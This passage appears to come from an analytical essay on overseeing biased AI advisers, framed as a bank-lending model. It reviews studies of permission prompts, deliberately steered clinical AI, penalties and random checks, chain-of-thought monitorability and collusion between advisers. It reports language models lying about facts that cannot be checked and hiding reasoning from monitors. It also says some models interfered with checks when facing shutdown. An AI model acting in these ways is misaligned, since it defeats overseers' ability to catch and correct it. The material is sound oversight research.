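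The two courts also had different concerns. The CJEU wanted a refused borrower to be able to get an explanation, while the Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency had given away its power. The FCC can also do much more than refuse. It appoints the company's board, approves its budget, answers its questions about unclear rules and hears appeals against its actions afresh. The credit manager's bank can refuse its tool's recommendations, but the vendor chose the training data and tuned the tool, and the manager sees only the memo.

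## How well people judge and check machine recommendations

A bank would have to plant some wrong memos to find out how often its credit manager stops them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test of people supervising Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

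### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. A separate AI classifier that checked each command blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped six of the 116 that the classifier let through.

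Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop might reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An approval rate proves little by itself, but this one is more worrying next to the test results. Rejecting 3 per cent of prompts at random would stop 3 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the tired testers managed only about 5. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough.)

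Users reject far more often, 39 per cent of the time, when the agent presents a plan for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but nobody tested it by planting bad plans, and a user may also reject a sound plan because she has thought of one she prefers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information to judge, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command.

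A single line can hide a great deal. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

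Many Claude Code users had also stopped reviewing commands, because they had told the agent not to ask for approval. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing permission prompts with the classifier as the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. It therefore had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were not protecting their own files and may have taken less care than real users do. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*,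 does cover ordinary actions. The classifier at that time wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 of them, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) broadly accepts the company's case and agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claim that the new mode stopped every attack in a test where outsiders hid malicious instructions in material the agent read.

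Nobody knows whether the testers misunderstood the dangerous command or never read it. Clearer prompts would help only people who read them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests as they arise.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors might be expected to check advice about a diagnosis more carefully than people check permission prompts, because diagnosis is their own job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, came close to testing the biased adviser of the theory. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, to make decisions about anonymised cases with the help of an AI model. Each physician used the same model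 under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

Physicians made the harmful choice at 2 per cent of the targeted decision points with the helpful instructions and at 49 per cent with the hostile ones. They made the correct choice at 83 per cent with the helpful instructions and at 25 per cent with the hostile ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the system. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation, and more experienced physicians did not clearly do better.

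Unlike the principal in the cheap-talk model, these physicians had no reason to expect bias, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have resisted it if warned. They avoided the harmful option about half the time, so they had not lost all control to the AI. Although they had the right to decide throughout, most of them lost much of their control without noticing.

A general warning may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had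 put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. This gap understates the effect of the flawed advice, because both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors, in which cues about the AI's accuracy raised average scores by 7.6 points. The cues included a rating of each answer by three other models.

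Errors that researchers plant in AI advice may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes by itself. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, now an old model, and left its mistakes unchanged. The study gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists, who worked either without AI or with advice in one of three formats.

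| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that radiologists repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

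Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no real explanation. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since the step-by-step version was right more often. The format still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was right, but not a significant one among the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

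The ranked list did worst, although doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. The 63 to 80 per cent range needs some caution because the AI's advice was wrong about different cases in each format, and a radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as the AI might have made that mistake unaided.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did offer some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Perhaps experience helps more against a bare rating than against a system that can give arguments for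 its advice, like the one in Barrit and colleagues' experiment.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. A credit manager with time to look at the file first could therefore write down a rough figure before opening the memo.

### People who override good advice

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six cases to diagnose, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.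 The physicians with access may have rejected the model's advice, or they may not have known how to ask for it.

In many American courts, a statistical algorithm (not a language model) estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, and the judge can override its recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

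All of the judges could see things that the algorithm could not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an attempt to explain why only some judges benefit from this extra information. Details that the researchers collected from case reports, such as where defendants lived and whether there were aggravating circumstances, helped to predict what the better judges would do. The weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, a principal with information of her own does better by making the decision herself, but that principal also knows how much weight her information deserves.

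A low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a released person commits a crime, the judge's decision may be easier to defend if it followed a lenient recommendation.

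Doctors may face similar pressure. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI. A doctor who correctly suspects an error then has a reason to follow the advice anyway, and better training in spotting errors would not remove that reason.

### Misjudging what an AI would choose

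Before delegating a decision to an AI, a principal has to predict what it will do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people can do this. In January 2025 they asked 300 Americans to make nine choices involving small sums of money, such as how much to gamble and how much to give to a stranger. The participants then guessed what GPT-4o had chosen, on average, when deciding for a busy user. They saw the instructions it was given and earned a bonus for each guess within 10 per cent of the actual average.

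| Decision | People's own average | Their average guess about the AI | The AI's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens gambled, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets two for each token given | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average guess about the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the AI chose. For the first gamble, people expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious. He, Shorrer and Xia call this anthropomorphic projection. They measure it with a number r, which is 1 if people fully anticipate how the AI differs from the average person and 0 if they expect no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

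People also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 tokens more than other people expected. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a giving problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Frequent AI users predicted no more accurately than others. In a second experiment with 300 new subjects, people projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but their average guesses about people were much closer to the truth.

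He, Shorrer and Xia use a simple model to work out how this affects delegation. A person can decide from what she already knows, put effort into studying the case, or delegate with no effort. If the AI's bias is b but she believes it is only rb, she expects to lose r²b² by delegating, while her true loss is b².

Suppose the lending tool's bias is 0.3. The credit manager would lose 0.09 by delegating and 0.083 by lending half every time, so she should never delegate. With r = 0.15, in the middle of the range the experiment found, she believes the bias is 0.045 and expects to lose only 0.002 by delegating. She therefore delegates unless studying the file costs her less than 0.002. If she knew the true bias, she would study the file whenever the cost was below 0.083.

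A less biased tool can make her worse off. Suppose r = 0.5 and she has no time to study files. If the tool's bias is 0.6, she believes it is 0.3 and expects to lose 0.09 by delegating, so she lends half instead and loses 0.083. The vendor then reduces the bias to 0.55. She now expects to lose 0.076 by delegating, so she delegates, but her actual loss is 0.30.

Projecting one's own tastes onto the tool has a similar effect. Suppose the tool suits the average bank perfectly, but each bank believes that the tool shares 40 per cent of its own difference from the average. A bank whose ideal loans differ from the average bank's by $450,000 will expect the tool to miss by $270,000. That is less than the typical error of $289,000 from deciding without advice, so the bank delegates, and the tool misses by the full $450,000. A bank that differs by $500,000 expects a miss of $300,000 and decides for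 itself. The more unusual bank ends up better off because it realises that the tool doesn't suit it.

The experiment measured beliefs, not delegation, so the excessive delegation is a prediction of the model. The subjects also received no feedback, whereas a credit manager sees a tool's recommendations every week and could learn what it tends to choose. GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models may choose more as people expect. He, Shorrer and Xia think the projection of personal tastes is more likely to last, since people with different tastes will still make different guesses about the same AI, and those guesses can't all be right.

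### What checking involves in practice

Even someone who distrusts an AI has to know where to look for its mistakes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output.

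The scientists checked the agent's steps and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with other flies. A lending tool might likewise recommend the right loan for one company by a method that fails for the next. Comparing its recommendations with known answers would expose the problem only if the bank tested enough companies.

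Reading every step an agent takes is a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two American presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. An agent's explanation afterwards is shorter but unreliable, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

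The lab's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything. Ryo could see this at a glance without relying on the agent's report, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of the check.

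It also misses some errors. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in science, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. To catch the error, Ryo would have to suspect it and check the frame numbers.

These scientists were in an unusually good position to find errors because they understood the method, had designed the tasks and were examining the agents as part of their job. Passi and Singh describe individual failures but don't estimate how many the lab missed. A credit manager with twenty minutes per memo has much less time than the scientists had, and may have less expertise.

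The lab could also have prevented some errors by telling the agent exactly what to do, but its members disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, which made its bad assumptions easier to see. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper code, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Other scientists would not write such detailed instructions, because writing them would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. In one small trial, the long prompt produced slightly better results but cost more to run.

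## How much checking restores control

The credit manager could have an analyst redo the tool's work on some of the loans. This would take a week per loan but reveal how much the company deserves without relying on the tool. Suppose the bank draws a share p of the memos at random, after the tool has written them, and redoes the analysis for those. The tool has the value of p but can't predict which memos the bank will draw.

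### Random checks without a penalty

When the manager checks a memo, she lends what the company deserves regardless of what the memo recommended, and the tool's loss is b². The memo affects the loan only when she doesn't check it, so the tool writes every memo as if nobody will check it. Checks therefore don't make the tool more honest. At b = 0.1, it still sends "small" for companies that deserve less than $300,000 and "large" for the rest.

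Her loss is zero on the loans she checks and unchanged on the others, so it averages (1 − p) times the loss from talk. Keeping the decision beats delegating it only if this is below b², which requires

p > 1 − b²/(loss from talk).

At b = 0.1 the loss from talk is 0.0308, so she has to check more than 68 per cent of the memos. The threshold falls to 34 per cent at b = 0.2 and rises to 84 per cent at b = 0.05. A better aligned tool needs more checking because the bank loses very little by delegating to it, while even a small bias makes its memos vague.

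Since most of her loss comes from the "large" memos, she might prefer to check only those. Suppose b = 0.1 and she checks half of the "large" memos and none of the "small" ones. After a check, the company gets the loan it deserves, and for a borderline company that serves the tool's objective better than a small loan. The tool therefore sends "large" more often, and the cut-off falls from $300,000 to about $228,000. She checks 39 per cent of all memos and loses 0.0202, compared with 0.0189 if she had checked the same share at random.

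She does much better if she can commit to accepting the tool's figure on every loan she doesn't check, and to overruling it only when a check shows that the figure is wrong. The tool then names its target each time, and her loss is

(1 − p)b².

This beats full delegation however rarely she checks. At b = 0.1, checking one memo in ten reduces her loss to 0.009. Without the commitment, she would have to check 71 per cent of the memos to do as well. The difficulty, as with full delegation, is that she has to leave a figure alone even though she knows it is $100,000 too high.

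A cap on loan size can replace some of this checking. With the best cap, the bank loses b² − 4b³/3. It would lose the same amount if it checked a share 4b/3 of the memos and committed to following the unchecked advice. That share is 13 per cent at b = 0.1 and 40 per cent at b = 0.3.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose now that the tool suffers a penalty F, measured in the same units as its loss, whenever a check shows that its figure was false. The manager believes every figure she doesn't check. If the tool reports the truth, she lends the right amount and the tool loses b². If it adds b to the figure, it gets its target when she doesn't check and loses b² + F when she does. Its average loss from lying is p(b² + F), so honesty is the better choice if

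p ≥ b²/(b² + F).

Without a penalty, the right-hand side is 1, so no checking rate below 100% makes the tool honest, because at worst a false memo gets the company the same loan an honest one would have. If the penalty is nine times b², checking one memo in ten is enough.

| Bias b | Checks needed for keeping the decision to beat delegating, no penalty | Checks needed for honest memos, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
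| 0.01 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 68% | 9.1% |
| 0.20 | 34% | 29% |

A penalty of 0.1 lowers the tool's payoff as much as a loan that misses its target by about $316,000. With this penalty, a tool with a small bias needs very little checking, because lying would raise its payoff only slightly. The manager also gets the right figure for every loan, including those she doesn't check.

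The manager no longer has to promise to accept unchecked figures, since they are true, but she does have to promise to keep checking. When the tool reports accurately, the checks find no errors, so a manager who decided each week whether to pay for them would stop. The tool would then go back to inflating its figures. A bank could avoid this by letting software draw the memos to be checked and assign the analysts.

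Soft information is also hard to check, because two honest analysts will rarely arrive at the same figure. Suppose the bank penalises the tool only if its figure is more than $50,000 too high. The tool will then add $50,000 to every figure. This does no harm if the manager knows the margin and subtracts it. The tool can't respond by adding more without risking the penalty, so the cycle of inflation and discounting stops there.

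### What a penalty means for an AI

A bank can't fine a language model. A penalty works only if it affects the goals of the system or its vendor and reaches whoever determines the memos' recommendations.

The most direct penalty is a lower reward in training. A developer can check a sample of the model's claims and reduce its reward for the false ones, and training will then favour policies that avoid them. The strength of this deterrent depends on how often the developer checks during training. If the model doesn't learn from its work at the bank, the bank's own checks can correct individual loans but don't deter false claims. They become a deterrent if the vendor uses the results to train the next version.

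This kind of penalty also applies only to lies the developer catches. If the checks catch half of all invented figures but no slanted judgements, training will discourage the first and may encourage the second. The condition on p has to hold separately for each way of misleading the manager. Withdrawing the tool could be a much larger penalty. Suppose the bank would stop using a tool it caught lying and would lend half of every request from then on. The tool's loss would rise by 1/12 on each later loan. If it expected to advise on ten more, F would be 0.83, and at b = 0.1 the bank could keep it honest by checking about one memo in 84. This works only if the tool gives later loans as much weight as the current one. Withdrawal would not penalize a model that has no memory between memos and no stake in later ones, though it would penalize the vendor. The bank must also be willing to carry out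 the threat, even though it would lose useful advice.

Retraining repairs the system by reducing b. If the system anticipates retraining and wants to keep its present aims, retraining is also a penalty. That could make the system more honest, but it also gives the system a reason to hide its aims or interfere with the checks, as some models have done in tests when they faced a shutdown.

### Catching a lie without learning the truth

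Redoing the analysis reveals what loan the company deserves, but many checks that take less work reveal less. If two dates in a memo contradict each other, the manager knows that something is false but not what the right loan is. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a receiver who gets only this kind of signal. When the sender lies, she detects it with probability p. The two sides' interests partly overlap, as in the loan model, and there is no outside penalty for lying.

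Even so, full honesty is possible at detection rates well below one half. At b = 0.1, it is possible for any detection rate p between about 4 and 98 per cent. The manager's reaction to a detected lie acts as the penalty. Suppose p is 5 per cent, a company deserves $400,000, and the tool reports $500,000. If the manager detects the lie, she lends nothing. The loan matches the tool's target 95 per cent of the time and misses it by $500,000 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.0125, compared with 0.01 if the tool had reported the truth.

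A bank would probably not act this way. A manager who knows the tool's bias would guess that the company deserves about $400,000 and lend that, which removes the penalty. The model permits the harsher reaction because nobody lies in an honest equilibrium, so if she detects a lie, she may believe anything about the company. For some low figures, she even has to threaten to lend the full million, because refusing the loan would not deter the tool from inflating the figure for a company that deserves almost nothing.

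Better detection can also make full honesty impossible because of these generous threats. Suppose p is 99 per cent and the manager lends the full $1 million whenever she catches a lie in a memo that recommends $190,000. For a company that deserves $900,000, the tool's target is also $1 million. If it recommends $190,000, she will almost certainly catch the lie and lend that amount, so its average loss is only 0.0066. Balbuzanov shows that full honesty becomes possible again when detection is certain. It is also possible at every sufficiently high p if the tool may report a range instead of an exact figure.

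The tool in this example at least wants stronger companies to get larger loans. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, contrast Balbuzanov's model with one by Dziuda and Salas (2018), in which the two sides have no common interest and full honesty is impossible. For example, if a tool always wants the largest possible loan, an honest memo about the weakest company gets it nothing. The manager can't threaten a worse response to a lie, and the lie might go undetected, so the tool has a reason to lie. Both models have many equilibria. Dziuda and Salas narrow them down with assumptions about what the receiver believes after something unexpected happens, while Balbuzanov asks only whether an honest equilibrium exists.

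In Min and Ederer's own model, the adviser commits to a rule in advance and lies more as detection improves. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of applicants are creditworthy and the tool's objective is to get as many approvals as possible. Without detection, it recommends all the creditworthy applicants and three in seven of the others. The manager approves 60 per cent of applicants and is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose she can detect half of the tool's lies. If the tool kept the same rule, the undetected recommendations would be more reliable than they need to be for her to follow them, so it recommends six in seven of the uncreditworthy applicants instead. She still approves 60 per cent of applicants and is right 70 per cent of the time.

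She gains only once she detects more than four lies in seven, because by then the tool already recommends everyone. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, she is right 83 per cent of the time. In this model, being caught carries no penalty in itself for the adviser, so this is again the case F = 0. Min and Ederer also find that better detection can leave the receiver worse off if the adviser's commitment is only partly binding.

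### Lies and omissions in an experiment

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested what language models do when a reader can check some claims but not others. One model, the sender, was given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It could lie or leave facts out, and each fact it stated slightly lowered its score. A second model, the receiver, had tools for checking half of the facts, but it could use them only a few times, and each use lowered its score. It then estimated all the facts. The sender scored higher when the receiver's estimates were accurate for some facts and high for others.

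The sender got no reward for persuasion in any round where a conclusive check contradicted one of its claims, and its instructions explained this. Some models lied anyway, but less about what the receiver could check. With 12 facts, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 for checkable facts and 0.21 for uncheckable ones on an index of how far claims departed from the truth. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.20 and 0.38. Kimi K2 was the most successful sender with 12 facts, partly because it lied aggressively. With 24 facts, receivers caught its lies more often, and Grok overtook it.

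Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. In a cheap-talk version, the receiver could check nothing, and Grok invented and exaggerated far more. In a disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every fact that Grok mentioned. Grok then largely stopped inventing facts, but it left out more and mentioned mainly the favourable ones. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

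These results come from only one pair of models, and the cheap-talk version also made claims free, so the missing checks may not explain all of the extra lying. The shift towards omission is still a warning for a bank that checks only what a memo contains, because checking every figure would not reveal that the tool had left out a lawsuit.

In theory, the manager can counter omissions by assuming the worst. If every company has a payment history and a memo doesn't mention it, she should assume it is bad. The tool would then mention any history better than she assumed, which would lead her to assume worse of the rest, until only the worst histories went unmentioned. This reasoning fails when some companies have no history to report, because she can't tell missing evidence from hidden evidence. A simple remedy is a form that lists what every memo must cover, although someone has to know what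 to put on the list.

The receivers could also have used their checks better. Grok judged the facts well as a receiver but spent too much on checking. Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a limit on its total checks. With 24 facts, its checking costs then fell by almost 19 per cent, and its estimates were no worse.

### Reading the model's reasoning

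Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this text takes much less work than redoing the analysis. If the lending tool writes that a larger loan will please the vendor, the manager can see the problem without a week of analysis. But the adviser produces this text as well as the advice, so reading it works as a check only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters and can't easily leave out the incriminating parts.

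In March 2026 the second condition looked fairly secure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. By December both conditions were weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies the monitorability of AI systems. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened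 faster than they expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of AISI's figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful.

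A full credit analysis takes a person a week, so a tool may still have to write down much of its reasoning to produce one. But to favour large loans, it might only have to choose a slightly generous growth rate, and current models could easily do that without writing down their reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Better pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, improves the model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

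An AI tool could suddenly become dishonest as its reasoning gradually becomes harder to read. Suppose reading the reasoning exposes a lie 30 per cent of the time and the penalty is nine times b². The tool is honest as long as the detection rate stays above 10 per cent. The bank would not notice the rate falling from 30 to 11 per cent, because the tool would still be honest and there would be no lies to catch. At 9 per cent, the tool would start inflating every figure.

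### What a check can cost

Someone has to pay for all this checking. If a check costs c, in the same units as the loss, checking every decision costs the bank c per loan. Delegating costs it b², so checking everything is worthwhile only if

c < b².

Suppose that lending $100,000 too much costs the bank $2,000 on average in defaults and tied-up capital, and that checking a loan takes a week of an analyst's time, which costs $3,000. The bank should then not check every loan at b = 0.1, but it should at b = 0.2, where each error costs $8,000. Without a penalty, checking only some of the loans doesn't change this calculation, because each check still saves b² and costs c.

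With a penalty, a single check also keeps the tool's reports truthful on other loans, so the bank can afford to pay up to b² + F per check. That limit is $22,000 when b and F are both 0.1. The bank would check one memo in eleven, at an average cost of $273 per loan, and avoid the $2,000 error on every loan.

As tools improve, b² shrinks quickly. If the bias halves to $50,000, the average error costs the bank only $500, and a $3,000 check looks even less worthwhile. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and experience. The first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that people could check in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, more work enters what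 they call the runaway risk zone, where it is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

In their model, companies rationally use AI systems they haven't verified, because they keep the gains while others bear some of the harm. If a bank bears only half the cost of its bad loans, it will check them only if c is below b²/2. The supply of people who can check may also shrink. Junior analysts learn to judge loans by analysing them, so a bank that automates their work trains fewer of the experts it will later need. (Catalini and colleagues also doubt that AI can fill the gap by checking other AI, since both may have the same blind spots.)

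The weak point of this argument is its assumption that verification will remain difficult. Bun's test suite and Ryo's plot of a walking fly were easy ways to check an AI's work. Catalini and colleagues accept that such tools help, and urge companies and governments to invest in them. But someone has to define a correct result before using a test or plot, which is harder to do for a judgement about a borrower's honesty.

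### When everyone stops checking

A bank may stop checking for sensible reasons and still add to a problem that makes every bank worse off. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does best by delegating to AI without checking, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone checked.

Suppose ten banks rely on a shared credit register, and each makes one loan. Checking a loan costs $1,000. A bank that skips the check expects to lose $500 on its own loan, and its errors enter the register and cost each of the other nine $200. Skipping saves the bank $500 whatever the others do. But if all ten skip, each expects to lose $2,300, made up of $500 on its own loan and $1,800 from the others' errors, compared with the $1,000 each would pay if they all checked.

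Habits make this harder to reverse. In Hila's account, users adjust how much they check according to their trust in the AI, the errors they notice and the effort checking takes. Users who trust the AI and care most about output check little, so they notice few errors and have little reason to check more. Careful users can't keep up, so they come under pressure to stop checking. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Over time, errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate the AI's work.

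Hila's model is conceptual and is not based on data. It assumes that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on how much harm unchecked errors do to others. If each bank's errors cost the others $20 instead of $200, all ten would be better off not checking. Hila also considers other outcomes, including one where a minority of users keep checking because they value accuracy or want to understand the work.

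Small groups may be able to agree on standards by talking, but larger ones probably need rules and penalties. In the example, charging banks more than $500 for each unchecked loan would be enough to make them all check. The regulator would need to know which loans the banks had checked. A manager's signature would not prove that she had checked a loan, though planted errors could show how carefully she was reading.

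## Using a second adviser as a check

Checking a memo takes an analyst a week because the analyst has to redo the work. A second AI tool could read the same file in minutes. It would have its own bias, and the manager couldn't verify its advice either, but she could compare the two reports. Under the right rule, each tool's report limits what the other can gain by lying.

### Two advisers on one loan

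Suppose one tool favours loans that are $100,000 too large and another favours loans that are $200,000 too large. They report at the same time, without access to each other's figures, and the manager lends the smaller amount.

If a company deserves $500,000 and the second tool reports that amount, the first can't get it a larger loan by reporting more, because the manager will use the smaller figure. Reporting less would reduce the loan, but the first tool is biased toward larger loans. The same reasoning applies to the second tool. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium, and the manager's loss is zero without any checks or penalties. If she delegated to the less biased tool, her loss would be 0.01.

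The rule fails if the tools collude. If both report $600,000, the first tool gets its target and the second can't raise the loan by itself, so neither can gain by changing its figure. The loan is also closer to both tools' targets than it would be if they reported honestly. Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* points out that advisers who can meet beforehand may well coordinate this way. Language models may produce the same loan without meeting. Those in the cheap-talk experiments mostly reported the state plus their bias, so two such tools would report $600,000 and $700,000, and the manager would lend $600,000, as if she had delegated to the first tool.

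Small errors also break the rule. Suppose each tool occasionally misreads a file without knowing it. If the second tool mistakenly reports a figure that is far too high, the first tool's figure decides the loan, and a higher figure would bring the loan closer to the first tool's target. When the second tool is right, the first tool loses nothing by exaggerating. So each tool has a reason to exaggerate, however rare the errors are. Battaglini proves that such errors always rule out truthful reporting about a single quantity, whatever the two biases are.

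When two tools make the same error, they don't disagree, so the manager gets no warning. If each tool misreads one file in ten and the errors are independent, both misread the same file one time in a hundred. If the errors instead come from faulty software that both tools use to extract the accounts, both misread the same file one time in ten, and their figures may agree each time.

### Advisers who speak in turn

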